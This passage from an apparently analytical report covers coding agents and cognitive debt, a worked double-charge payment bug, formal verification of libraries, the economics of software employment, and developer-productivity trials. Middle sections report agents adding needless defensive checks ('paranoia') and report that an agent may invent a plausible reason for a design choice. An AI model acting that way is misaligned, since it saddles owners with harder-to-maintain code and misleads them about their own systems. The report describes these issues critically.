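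Software teams have two advantages over Bainbridge's operators. They can often restore an earlier version and look for the fault without time pressure, unless money or private data has already been lost. They can also ask an agent to find the fault, whereas a plant's control computer in 1983 couldn't explain what had gone wrong. A supervisor whose skills have faded is therefore in less trouble than Bainbridge's argument suggests, as long as the agent identifies the fault correctly.

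Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, is more concerned with what whole teams forget. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a group of students on her entrepreneurship course who were building a product quickly. They got stuck in the eighth week, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

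Engineers already called problems like the messy code technical debt, the later cost of shortcuts in an implementation. Storey calls the students' other problem cognitive debt, the growing gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand. The students also had what she calls intent debt, because they hadn't recorded their goals and reasons. She thinks AI may reduce technical debt while increasing the other two. People can accept good code from an agent without working out roughly what it does, which they would have to do to write even bad code themselves.

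In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) presents a tool meant to help developers keep track of the reasons behind their software. One evening she made more than 20 changes to the tool with an AI's help and recorded none of them. The next day, an AI audit found that one new design decision contradicted one her records still listed as current. A new colleague relying on those records would have learned the opposite of what the code did. Finding the contradiction counts in the agents' favour, but the AI then had to ask Storey what she had decided and why.

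Other developers report similar experiences. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, analysed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found that cognitive debt can build up unnoticed while the tests pass. It shows when somebody has to change or repair the software. One writer described a ten-minute repair turning into "a four-hour forensic investigation" because nobody understood the system any more. These accounts make the problem believable but can't show how common it is, because the researchers searched for writing about lost understanding. The number of articles also peaked the month after a blog post by Storey, one of the study's authors, made the term popular.

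### A card charged twice

Lost understanding matters mainly because several important qualities of software hardly show in ordinary use. One is security. The clinic's rescheduling link might contain an appointment number that anyone could change to see another patient's appointment, but an honest patient will never try. Another is speed and cost at scale. A page that looks up every appointment separately works well with 30 test appointments, but could be slow and expensive with 300,000. Ease of change is hidden too, because the extra copy of the opening-hours rule does no harm until the hours change. Ordinary use also hardly shows what a program does when a disk, a network or another company's computer fails.

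A payment service might charge customers' cards for online shops, using an identifier on each request to recognise repeats. When a request arrives, the service looks for the identifier in its records. If it isn't there, the service charges the card and then records the identifier. This usually takes less than a second, but occasionally the service stalls after charging the card and before recording the identifier. The shop's computer receives no confirmation of the charge, so after a while it sends the request again. The service finds no record of the identifier and charges the card a second time.

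Suppose that this happens to 1 payment in 100,000. If the service handles 2 million payments a month, it will charge about 20 customers twice. Now suppose that a careful user with taste makes 1,000 trial payments before accepting the software. The chance of seeing even one double charge is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%.

A 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once in testing would take about 300,000 trial payments, and only if the test system stalls as often as the real one. It may not if hardly anyone else is using it. Measurements after release might not help much either, because twenty complaints among 2 million payments are easy to miss and could be mistaken for customers clicking twice.

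The obvious repair, recording the identifier before charging the card, fails if the service stalls between those two steps. On the retry, the service finds the identifier and reports that the customer has paid, so the shop sends out goods for free. A better design records that a charge has *started* and, when a repeat request arrives, checks with the card company whether the payment went through.

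There are several ways to catch the original fault. The code looks tidy, so a reader would have to know that shops resend requests to notice the problem with making the charge before the record. A tester could use fault injection, or breaking something on purpose. If the tester stops the service between the two steps and resends the request, the double charge happens every time. Engineers can also state a rule that the software must obey, such as that no identifier leads to two charges. *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) explains property-based testing, in which a program tries random inputs to see if any of them break the rule. Random payments alone would have the same chance of exposing the fault as the trial user did, so somebody has to think of adding random stalls. Engineers can also write the rule as a formal specification, which is mathematically precise, and have a tool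 look for any sequence of requests, stalls and restarts that violates it.

Agents can do all of these checks cheaply. But as with the baker's backups, somebody has to know to ask for them, and a shop owner may never have heard that a computer can carry out a request and fail to report that it did. Double charging is a well-known problem, so a current agent would probably avoid it without being told. The more worrying faults break rules that matter to one company and aren't in any textbook.

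Agents are also getting better at finding what security researchers call "logic bugs", flaws that make software break the implicit rules about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs are hard to detect because they rarely trigger the failures, such as crashes, that automated tools look for. The company's researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. This suggests that people may not need much expertise to ask for the search, although the model still needs something from which to infer the rule.

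### Ignorance and paranoia

The double charge is a mistake a beginner might make, and agents in late 2026 seldom make beginners' mistakes. Goedecke (2026), in *You have to beat the models at something*, writes that he hasn't seen a coding agent make something up or commit a simple logical error in a long time. At the start of the year, he still thought agents could not make working changes to large codebases, but he had abandoned that view by August.

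Goedecke now finds that agents make mistakes mainly because they do not know the codebase. They write code that already exists in another module, put a change in the wrong system, or ignore the company's usual style. Other mistakes come from what he calls "paranoia". An agent may check three times for a bad value that is possible in theory but never occurs, or design a complicated system to avoid showing data that is ten milliseconds old. He compares the agent to a clever engineer who has just joined the company. Someone who has been there longer can say that a risk is worth taking to save three thousand lines of code.

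Most of these mistakes don't make the software misbehave, so a user wouldn't notice them, and some make it look better than it is. Armin Ronacher, in a June post collected by emschwartz.me, complains that agents keep adding small defences that make a system seem more robust but harder to understand. Bainbridge had noticed that automatic control in a plant can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is out of control. In software, a shop's website might use yesterday's exchange rate whenever today's fails to arrive. The page would keep working, and weeks may pass before anyone learns that the rates have stopped coming.

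Goedecke also thinks that agents can't reliably review each other's work, which is what Monperrus wants them to do. Two copies of the same model will make the same assumptions, and even different models tend to lack knowledge of the system and be overcautious, because none of them has spent years working with it. A reviewing agent that always finds something to criticise can make the code worse, since the coding agent responds by adding more defences.

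This is one engineer's experience, with no counts to support it. The ignorance seems partly curable with instructions like Calçado's or a better search of the repository. Goedecke accepts that an agent might not have the problem if it learned continuously from its work or could take in vastly more text at once. The problem would also matter less if agents did all the maintenance and messy code didn't hinder them, but Storey cites research in which agents, like people, struggled with poor-quality code.

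Ewerlöf has practical as well as legal reasons for insisting that whoever is responsible for software must understand it. Most of the cost of software comes after it is written, in keeping it reliable, secure and able to cope with more users. The owner has to predict how the system will behave and repair it when the AI fails. Ewerlöf also suspects that the people most confident in agents' work are those who don't read it. Vardan Torosyan, another engineer in the emschwartz.me collection, says more gently that you can own code you didn't write unless you refuse to understand it.

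Ewerlöf is right that an owner needs to understand something, but it may not have to be the code. The head of an airline answers for the safety of engines she couldn't repair. She needs to know which inspections the engines get, what the inspectors would miss, and whom to trust when the inspectors disagree. The owner of the payment service could know that it must never charge twice after a failure, and which test shows that it doesn't. That is less than Ewerlöf demands, but much more than a user would learn from making a few payments.

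### Rebuilding the understanding later

Goedecke values familiarity with a codebase but thinks Naur asked for too much of it. Goedecke wrote in July 2026 (*In defense of not understanding your codebase*) that everybody working on a large system has a partly wrong theory of it. Naur's example of a large program had 200,000 lines. GCC, a widely used compiler, had about half that in 1987 and more than 14 million lines by 2015, too many for anyone to keep in their head.

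Storey grants this, saying that software has never needed one person who understood all of it, only enough understanding across the team to make changes safely. Her wording seems better, and it limits what Goedecke's point can prove. If each of 500 engineers knows a small part of a system, a question about refunds can still go to someone who knows that part, but it has to go to an agent if none of them has read any of the system.

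A partial understanding of a program might be good enough. Naur believed that a new team can't recover a program's theory from its documents and would usually do better to throw the program away and start again. Goedecke calls this "dead wrong" because large systems contain thousands of quirks that nobody could reproduce from scratch. He has taken over abandoned code by following one process from start to finish and working outwards. He says agents make it harder to build a detailed theory but let people build a partial one quickly.

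Jani Hartikainen (2026), in *In defense of understanding the theory of the program*, replies that Goedecke has misread Naur. A newcomer can form a working model of a program but can't recover the original theory, because the code doesn't contain all the thinking that went into it. This is probably what Naur meant, but it makes Naur's claim less important, because people can maintain a program without the original theory if their own is good enough for the next change.

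Finished software sometimes does not show why its developers made a choice. Suppose a payment service waits 11 seconds for one bank because that bank's computers take 10 seconds to answer at night. An agent can see the number but not the reason. If asked for the reason, it may make up a plausible one, which one developer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues considers worse than admitting that it doesn't know. If the agent then cuts the wait below 10 seconds to speed up the checkout, the daytime tests will pass, but payments may fail at night. Storey says that teams should record their intentions when they make a decision, since recovering them later can be impossible.

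Agents may be better than people have been at preserving the reasons for decisions. Engineers worked out a lot over lunch and never wrote it down, but an agent's instructions and conversations are already text, which a team can keep. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports on two meetings of researchers and practitioners, held in Singapore and New York, where people from industry said they were putting more effort into preserving specifications, prompts and records of what their agents did. Those records would preserve the reason for the 11 seconds if somebody had told the agent about the bank, but if the agent chose the number only because the tests passed with it, there would be no further reason to record.

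Rebuilding the understanding on demand also requires somebody to notice that they need it. An agent could probably trace the double charge within minutes of receiving a complaint. Until then, the payment service appears to be working, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

### Proofs instead of reading

The most ambitious reply is that a mathematical proof could make reading the code unnecessary. In formal verification, someone writes down exactly what a program must do, then proves that it does so for every input the statement covers. A small program, the proof checker, confirms each step. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. Language models suit this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof they write, and they can try again.

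Formal verification used to take years of expert work, but agents have changed that. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, working with a company called Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No person will ever read them, but nobody needs to if the proof checker is reliable.

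OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the researchers automatically turned existing crash tests into formal specifications. Where a test had tried many inputs, Claude had to prove that no input up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. One, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. A human reviewer could have read that code many times without seeing the bug, so proofs are better than reading for finding this kind of fault.

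But the proofs cover only what their specifications mention. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the results apply to 239 entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. They establish that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that always gave the wrong answer could meet that standard, and so could the payment service, which charges the card twice without crashing.

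In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes rules that apply to every program, such as not using memory that belongs to something else, from rules that apply to one program, such as that nobody can vote twice. An agent can take the universal rules from a textbook, but somebody has to supply the specific ones unless a document already does. Most companies have no such document for their own software, but zlib, a compression format, has a published standard. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows that standard, which is a much stronger result than showing that the code doesn't crash.

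Writing a specification for the payment service is harder than it looks. It has to require that no identifier ever leads to more than one charge, and also that every accepted payment eventually leads to a charge. Without the second requirement, a service that never charges anybody would meet the specification. The proof also depends on a model of the conditions in which the service runs. If the model assumes that the service never stalls between charging the card and recording the identifier, the faulty program will pass even though it can charge a customer twice.

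With a couple of short prompts, Boris Cherny recently had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise part of Anthropic's own software and got 16 bug fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. They argue that the hard part is now choosing what to specify and what to assume. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to emphasise the part that still needs experts, but the payment example suggests that they are right.

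The participants in Roychoudhury and colleagues' meetings reached a similar view from the opposite starting point. They thought that developers already accept agents' code with so little scrutiny that human review is an unreliable safeguard, and that machine-checkable specifications should replace it. Agents can draft these from documentation, code and bug reports, and people would judge whether the drafts match what was intended. But an agent working from the code may include its bugs in the specification as intended behaviour. Avoiding that takes someone who understands the business and knows how computers fail, though not necessarily someone who reads code every day.

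A proof also doesn't show whether a program will be easy to change, unless someone finds a way to specify that. But it can make a badly organised program less dangerous to change. If a new feature breaks a rule in the specification, the proof fails, and the team finds out before its customers do. The clinic could keep its two copies of the opening-hours rule if it had a proof that they always agree.

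A company where nobody knows about retries and stalls could ask an agent to list everything that might go wrong and write a specification for each item. The list would probably include the double charge. If Goedecke is right that agents are overly cautious, it would also include many dangers that will never matter, each with its own checks to build and maintain. Somebody would have to decide which dangers to leave out.

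## When cheaper code means more engineers and when it means fewer

Deciding which dangers a program can ignore may stay a human job. How many people can earn a living from it depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper, and on how much human work each piece of software still takes.

Suppose agents cut the engineering time for the clinic's rescheduling button from four days to one, and cut it by the same proportion for all other software. If software companies compete, the price also falls to a quarter. If customers bought the same software as before, the industry would need only a quarter of its engineers. But at the lower price, the clinic may also order an online form for repeat prescriptions, and bakeries that could never afford their own software may order some.

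Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Call it *e*, and assume for now that it is the same at every price. If the labour in each piece of software falls by a factor of *k*, so does the price. Purchases then rise by a factor of *k*^*e*, and each purchase takes 1/*k* as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of

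*k*^*e* × 1/*k* = *k*^(*e* − 1).

With *k* = 4, an elasticity of 0.5 halves employment, an elasticity of 1 leaves it unchanged, and an elasticity of 1.5 doubles it. James Bessen derives the same dividing line in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). When elasticity is above 1, customers spend more on software in total as prices fall, and that extra money can pay for more engineers. A larger *k* magnifies whichever effect *e* produces, so faster progress isn't bad for jobs in itself.

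Optimists about programming jobs often argue by analogy with coal. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became cheap enough for new uses. Willison (2024) wondered whether the same "Jevons paradox" would apply to code, with cheap custom software making it easier to justify hiring engineers. In an example from the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, AI makes programmers ten times as productive and creates twenty times as many opportunities to use them, so the world needs twice as many programmers. If the lower price of code creates those opportunities, the price elasticity of demand is about 1.3.

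The paradox is only a name for what happens when the elasticity is above 1, so it can't show that software's elasticity is that high. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) uses it as a rough guide and leaves the size of the response as an empirical question. The blogger davidsj, in *Jevons Inversion*, objects that those who apply the paradox usually assume the same people will do the work. The objection is a good one because a more efficient steam engine still needed coal, whereas software can increasingly be made with something other than an engineer's time.

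The elasticity can also change. American cotton workers became nearly thirty times as productive during the nineteenth century, but people consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so (ignoring trade) making it took about three times as much labour. When cloth was expensive, many uses for it weren't worth the price. As it got cheaper, people bought a second shirt and then curtains, until they had most of the cloth they wanted. Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and he finds similar declines for steel and cars. American mills employed over 300,000 production workers to weave cloth in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

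In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) argues that software hasn't reached that point. By his figures, American developers' productivity has grown by 6.0% a year since 2022 and software output by about 9.3%, so the number of developers has continued to rise, though coders' jobs have grown more slowly since ChatGPT, according to a Federal Reserve analysis. Bessen takes the faster growth in output as a sign of elastic demand. But customers may have bought more software for reasons unrelated to its price, such as being richer or because AI created new things to build. Rapid growth in output shows that demand has been strong, but not necessarily that it responds strongly to price.

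### When people become a small part of the cost

The formula assumes that labour is the only cost. Agents also need computing power, which puts a floor under the price. Suppose that software used to cost 1 per unit, all of it labour, and that agents now do a share *s* of the work with computing that costs *c* per unit. The price is then (1 − *s*) + *c*, and employment is

(1 − *s*) × ((1 − *s*) + *c*)^(−*e*).

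The table shows what happens if computing costs 0.05 per unit. The numbers are invented, and employment before agents is 1.

| Share of work agents do | Price | Software bought, *e* = 1.5 | Employment, *e* = 1.5 | Employment, *e* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 17 | 1.72 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 68 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 99.9% | 0.051 | 87 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

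When the share of the work done by agents rises from 50% to 90%, each piece of software needs only a fifth as much human work. But the price falls by almost three quarters, so customers buy seven times as much software and employment rises. When the agents' share rises from 99% to 99.9%, human work per piece falls to a tenth, but the price barely falls because most of it now pays for computing. Customers buy only 28% more, so employment falls by about 87%.

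Employment starts to fall when labour's share of the price, multiplied by the elasticity, drops below 1. With an elasticity of 1.5, this happens when labour's share falls below two thirds, which in this example is when agents do 90% of the work. If the elasticity is 1 or less, employment falls from the start, because labour's share is always less than 1 and so the product is too.

Suppose the work left to people halves every year. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment grows in each of the first three years, reaching 1.71 times its original level. It falls below that original level in the sixth year and is under a tenth of it by the tenth. By then, customers spend more than four times as much on software as they did before agents, but engineers receive only about 2% of the money.

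Cheaper computing would delay the fall in employment. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of solving at least 60% of the tasks in one coding benchmark fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 eight months later. If *c* is 0.01 instead of 0.05, employment peaks at 3.8 when agents do 98% of the work, but it is still below its starting level when they do 99.9%. If agents do all the work, nobody is employed, however low the price. Bessen makes the same exception, since his rule covers only technology that automates part of a job.

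The example treats software as a single product with a constant elasticity. If demand behaves as it did for cloth, the number of engineers falls sooner. But agents might do nearly all the work on booking pages while engineers still do half the work on payment systems, and many engineers could then move to payment systems.

### The slowest step

Agents may also do a much smaller share of the work than their coding speed suggests. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes, a limit known in computer design as Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 30% of a team's time, even instant coding would raise the team's output by at most about 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). The other 70% of the time still goes to finding out what the clinic wants, reviewing the change and releasing it.

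Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this effect among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

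The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage of software production combines the output of the previous stage with more effort, from people or AI. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of turning it into a finished product. (This is a different elasticity from *e*.) Suppose that 1% more code normally produces 0.5% more output at the next stage. In their model, even unlimited code would then raise the next stage's output by a factor of only

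(1 − 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26,

as long as the effort at that stage stays the same. It needn't stay the same, since developers who spend less time writing code can spend more on review, and agents are taking over later stages too. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a release with three new features counts the same as a release with one. Still, the drop from 180% to 30% is too large to ignore.

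A bottleneck can make the people who work at it more valuable. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step ruins good work in the others. Ten steps that each go right 99% of the time give a good product 90% of the time, but if one of them goes right only half the time, the figure drops to 46%. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, adds that a worker who hands some steps to a machine has more time for the rest and can do them better. Workers' income can therefore rise when a firm automates part of their job.

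In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. Gans points out that lawyers in that position might instead have less legal work to share among them. The worked example suggests that, with computing at 0.05 per unit, everyone keeps their job only if demand elasticity is at least about 1.2.

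Firms may also remove a human step before agents are better at it. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence in which AI can carry out several consecutive steps without a person. In this model, it can make sense to give AI a step that people are relatively better at. Human code review could be such a step, because it sits between an agent's coding and an agent's release, and stopping for a person delays both.

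Suppose a feature used to take 100 hours of human work and now takes ten, nine of them spent reading the code and one spent describing the feature and trying it out. If the engineer stops reading the code, the agents' share of the work rises from 90% to 99%, and employment in the table falls from 1.72 to 0.68. So turning engineers into users with taste could also end the growth in their numbers, unless they find other work to fill the nine hours.

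### Which part of the job agents take

An occupation can also grow while its pay falls. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept tasks that required problem-solving. Their numbers in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, but their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Inventory clerks lost tasks that required training, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking shelves. Their numbers rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

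Autor and Thompson argue that workers must be able to do every task in their job that people still do. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, only people who can do the hard ones qualify, and they can charge more. If it takes over the hard tasks, many more people qualify, which pushes pay down. The pattern held across 303 occupations. Their model assumes that demand for an occupation's work has an elasticity above 1, and they concede in a footnote that the number of accounting clerks may have declined because customers had all the accounting they needed.

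Coding agents can have opposite effects on senior and junior software engineers. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson describe writing routine code as an easy part of a senior engineer's job but the most expert part of a junior's. They therefore expect senior engineers' pay to rise and entry-level pay to fall. They also think employment may grow as the field draws in what this report calls users with taste, people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

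Software engineers' pay depends on which kind of taste the job still requires. If a person must still judge whether a design will fail or become costly, software engineers will resemble the accounting clerks, with fewer jobs and better pay. If agents can supply that judgement too, the remaining work is describing software and trying it out, which many people can do, and software engineers would resemble the inventory clerks, with more jobs and lower pay. Boris Cherny's prediction of 100 times as many engineers fits this second outcome quite well, but Laurie Voss's well-paid product engineers need a skill that most people lack. Dash (2026), in *What do coders do after AI?*, expects employers to give routine coding to lower-paid product staff who will delegate it to AI.

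So far, the predicted newcomers haven't appeared in large firms' hiring. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) finds that adopting GitHub Copilot led firms to hire fewer junior engineers for code-heavy roles. The newcomers may be working under other job titles. Another possibility, described in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), is that a firm can keep its most expert job intact and eliminate the less expert role that included the automated task. That seems a natural choice for a software team whose senior engineers can give the work to an agent instead of a junior colleague.

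Even the accounting clerks' outcome may not last. Autor and Thompson note that for a short time a person working with a chess program could beat both the best human players and the best programs, but the programs soon improved until the person added nothing.

### Earlier ends of programming

O'Reilly is optimistic mainly because programming has "ended" several times already. The first programmers connected circuits by hand for each calculation. Their successors entered instructions as ones and zeros by flipping switches, then wrote them in assembly language, which uses short words for a machine's basic operations. Fortran and COBOL later let programmers write one statement in place of many instructions. Each change made most of the old skill unnecessary, but the number of programmers grew each time.

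The change to high-level languages comes closest to the formula. Roger Clarke, a writer on information systems, recalls that programmers in the 1970s wrote about as many lines a day as earlier programmers had, so they got more done when each line did more. High-level languages also required less skill. Demand evidently grew fast enough to employ all the programmers. But computers were also becoming much cheaper, which would have created a lot of demand for programs even if writing them had become no easier.

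In the preface to his 1982 book *Application development without programmers*, the technology writer James Martin predicted that new languages would change "the entire fabric" of business computing, and that many programmers would instinctively resist. The languages were nonprocedural, meaning that users stated the result they wanted without listing the steps. Martin was partly right. Office workers now use spreadsheets and database queries to do things that once needed a programmer. But companies also had long backlogs of programs they wanted, so programmers still had plenty to do.

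Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools were another attempt in the 1980s. An engineer drew diagrams of a system, and the tool generated code from them. These tools didn't replace programmers either, partly because drawing a diagram precise enough to produce a working program took almost as much thought as writing the program.

This history supports the claim that cheaper programming can create more programming jobs. It is weaker evidence about agents, because compilers, query languages and CASE tools all needed someone to supply a precise description, while an agent can start from a vague one, fill in the gaps and test the result. The earlier tools correspond to the upper rows of the table, where elastic demand increases employment, so their success doesn't rule out a collapse in employment in the lower rows.

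By contrast, the number of phone calls could grow enormously without creating work for telephone operators once automatic exchanges let callers dial for themselves. Operators had connected each call by hand, but an ordinary call no longer needed one. Lift operators lost their jobs in much the same way once passengers could press the buttons.

Such cases look rare in Bessen's review of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census. He finds that by 2010 only lift operators had disappeared mainly because of automation. But an occupation can lose 95% of its workers, as American weaving mills did, and still appear in the census.

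Gans cites bank tellers as a reminder that demand often grows as work is reorganised. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. But according to an article in Fortune (2026), cash machines didn't increase the number of tellers in the long run, and accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew. Both accounts of the tellers can be right, because the number of tellers held up for decades before it fell.

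With telephones and lifts, customers took over the part the machine didn't do, because dialling a number or pressing a button was easier than dealing with an operator. If directing a coding agent becomes that easy, the clinic's manager won't hire anyone to do it for her. High-level languages are a better comparison if directing an agent still requires unusual knowledge of what can go wrong.

### How much software people could want

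People who expect nearly unlimited demand for software point to how much nobody has automated yet. In *Coding Is Dead (…But It Still Smells Funny)*, Tornhill says he thinks the supply of such tasks is infinite and growing. He argues that programming would already be trivial if people had stuck to the problems of the 1970s, but they used each improvement in tools to attempt something harder. O'Reilly gives the example of film-making, where a single frame of a recent superhero film may take as long to render as the whole of the first Pixar film did, because studios used faster computers to draw better fur and water.

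*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* adds that cheap development changes which software is worth having. The baker's order system was always technically possible, but it wasn't worth $50,000. Many thousands of small businesses are in her position, as are departments in every large company. Agents can also adapt a program whenever its user's needs change, which creates demand for software that nobody would have bothered to order.

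Companies that need the number of engineers to grow are inclined to believe it will. GitLab, which sells software teams a place to store and review code, announced in May 2026 that it expected more software and more builders than ever. Willison hopes so too, but advises treating GitLab's opinion with caution because its business relies on a growing number of engineers and its share price had halved in a year.

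Unlimited wants don't guarantee an elasticity above 1, though. If the elasticity is 0.5 and software becomes 100 times cheaper, people will buy ten times as much of it, and still more each time the price falls further, but making it will take only a tenth as many engineers. Optimists therefore need to show that total spending on software will rise, which is a much stronger claim than that people will always want more software.

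People also have limited time to use software. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found a broad increase in new applications since mid-2025. But total use of new applications in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four marketplaces. Either the extra applications weren't very good or people had trouble finding them. This suggests that consumers may be closer to having enough apps than the number of unsolved problems implies. The finding is weak evidence about software that companies build for internal use, where a program with six users can be well worth having.

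Customers may also meet their new demand by building software themselves. Malo and colleagues compare the cost of buying software with the full cost of building it, including checking, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. Agents make building cheaper, so more organisations can do it. In a McKinsey survey they cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the equivalent with coding agents. However, packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, so there is no sign yet of a general move away from buying.

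When customers build their own software, engineers could gain or lose jobs. A hospital that stops paying for a scheduling product might hire two engineers to run its own, and thousands of organisations doing the same could employ more engineers than the vendors lose. But a receptionist might instead build the replacement with an agent in an afternoon, which would meet a real demand and add to the world's software without involving an engineer.

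At present the receptionist would probably need help. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, an open-source project whose developers used agents to create twelve alternatives to products such as Photoshop and Excel. The project grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, but according to its own roadmaps, the typical application is only 50% ready for real work. Tornhill estimates that about 95% of a software product's cost comes after its first release. Engineers' jobs therefore depend more on how much of the work after release agents can do alone than on how fast agents can produce a first version.

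## Randomised trials of speed and learning

How many engineers the software industry needs also depends on how much human time AI saves, which is hard to measure. People who use AI tools may get more done than others because the tools help, or because energetic people are the first to try new tools. Demirer and colleagues compared adopters with developers who had been similarly active, but two developers with the same GitHub record can still differ in ambition, or in how busy they are about to be. In a randomised trial, people or tasks are randomly assigned to use AI or not. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a large gap between their results probably comes from the AI.

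A trial with social scientists suggests how much this can matter. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't. Anthropic also gave two months of Claude Code to 400 researchers, whom it picked at random from people who weren't yet using agents. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Part of the voluntary adopters' lead therefore probably came from the sort of people they were. (Six months is a short time in which to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still produce some.)

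*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026), a non-randomised study, followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but reviews changed in the same way in projects where no agents were active. Without this control group, the change could have been mistaken for complacency caused by working with agents.

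A randomised trial can still use an unrealistic task or a meaningless measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, though a typical study uses only five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple claim that holds in all circumstances. Trials also take months to run and write up, and the models change in the meantime.

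### From a toy server to million-line projects

In the best-known early trial, now mostly of historical interest, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those who had GitHub Copilot, which then only completed code, finished 55.8% faster, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). The programmers could see the automatic tests that the server had to pass, and Copilot's training data probably included many similar servers. In later trials, which covered 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that the gain was concentrated among junior developers, and that seniors who knew their code well sped up little or not at all.

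Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected that such trials count things like pull requests, and a developer with an assistant can split one change into two pull requests without doing any more work. At METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, they designed a trial to avoid this problem and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

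METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. On average, they had worked for five years on their project, which had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features that needed work, broke up anything that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed for each task, so AI couldn't influence what counted as a task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on reviewers' comments. METR's researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in detail.

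The researchers wanted to know the percentage change in working time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

If AI halved the time, *S* would be −50%. Across 246 tasks the estimate was +19%, so developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) later reported a confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, of +2% to +39%.

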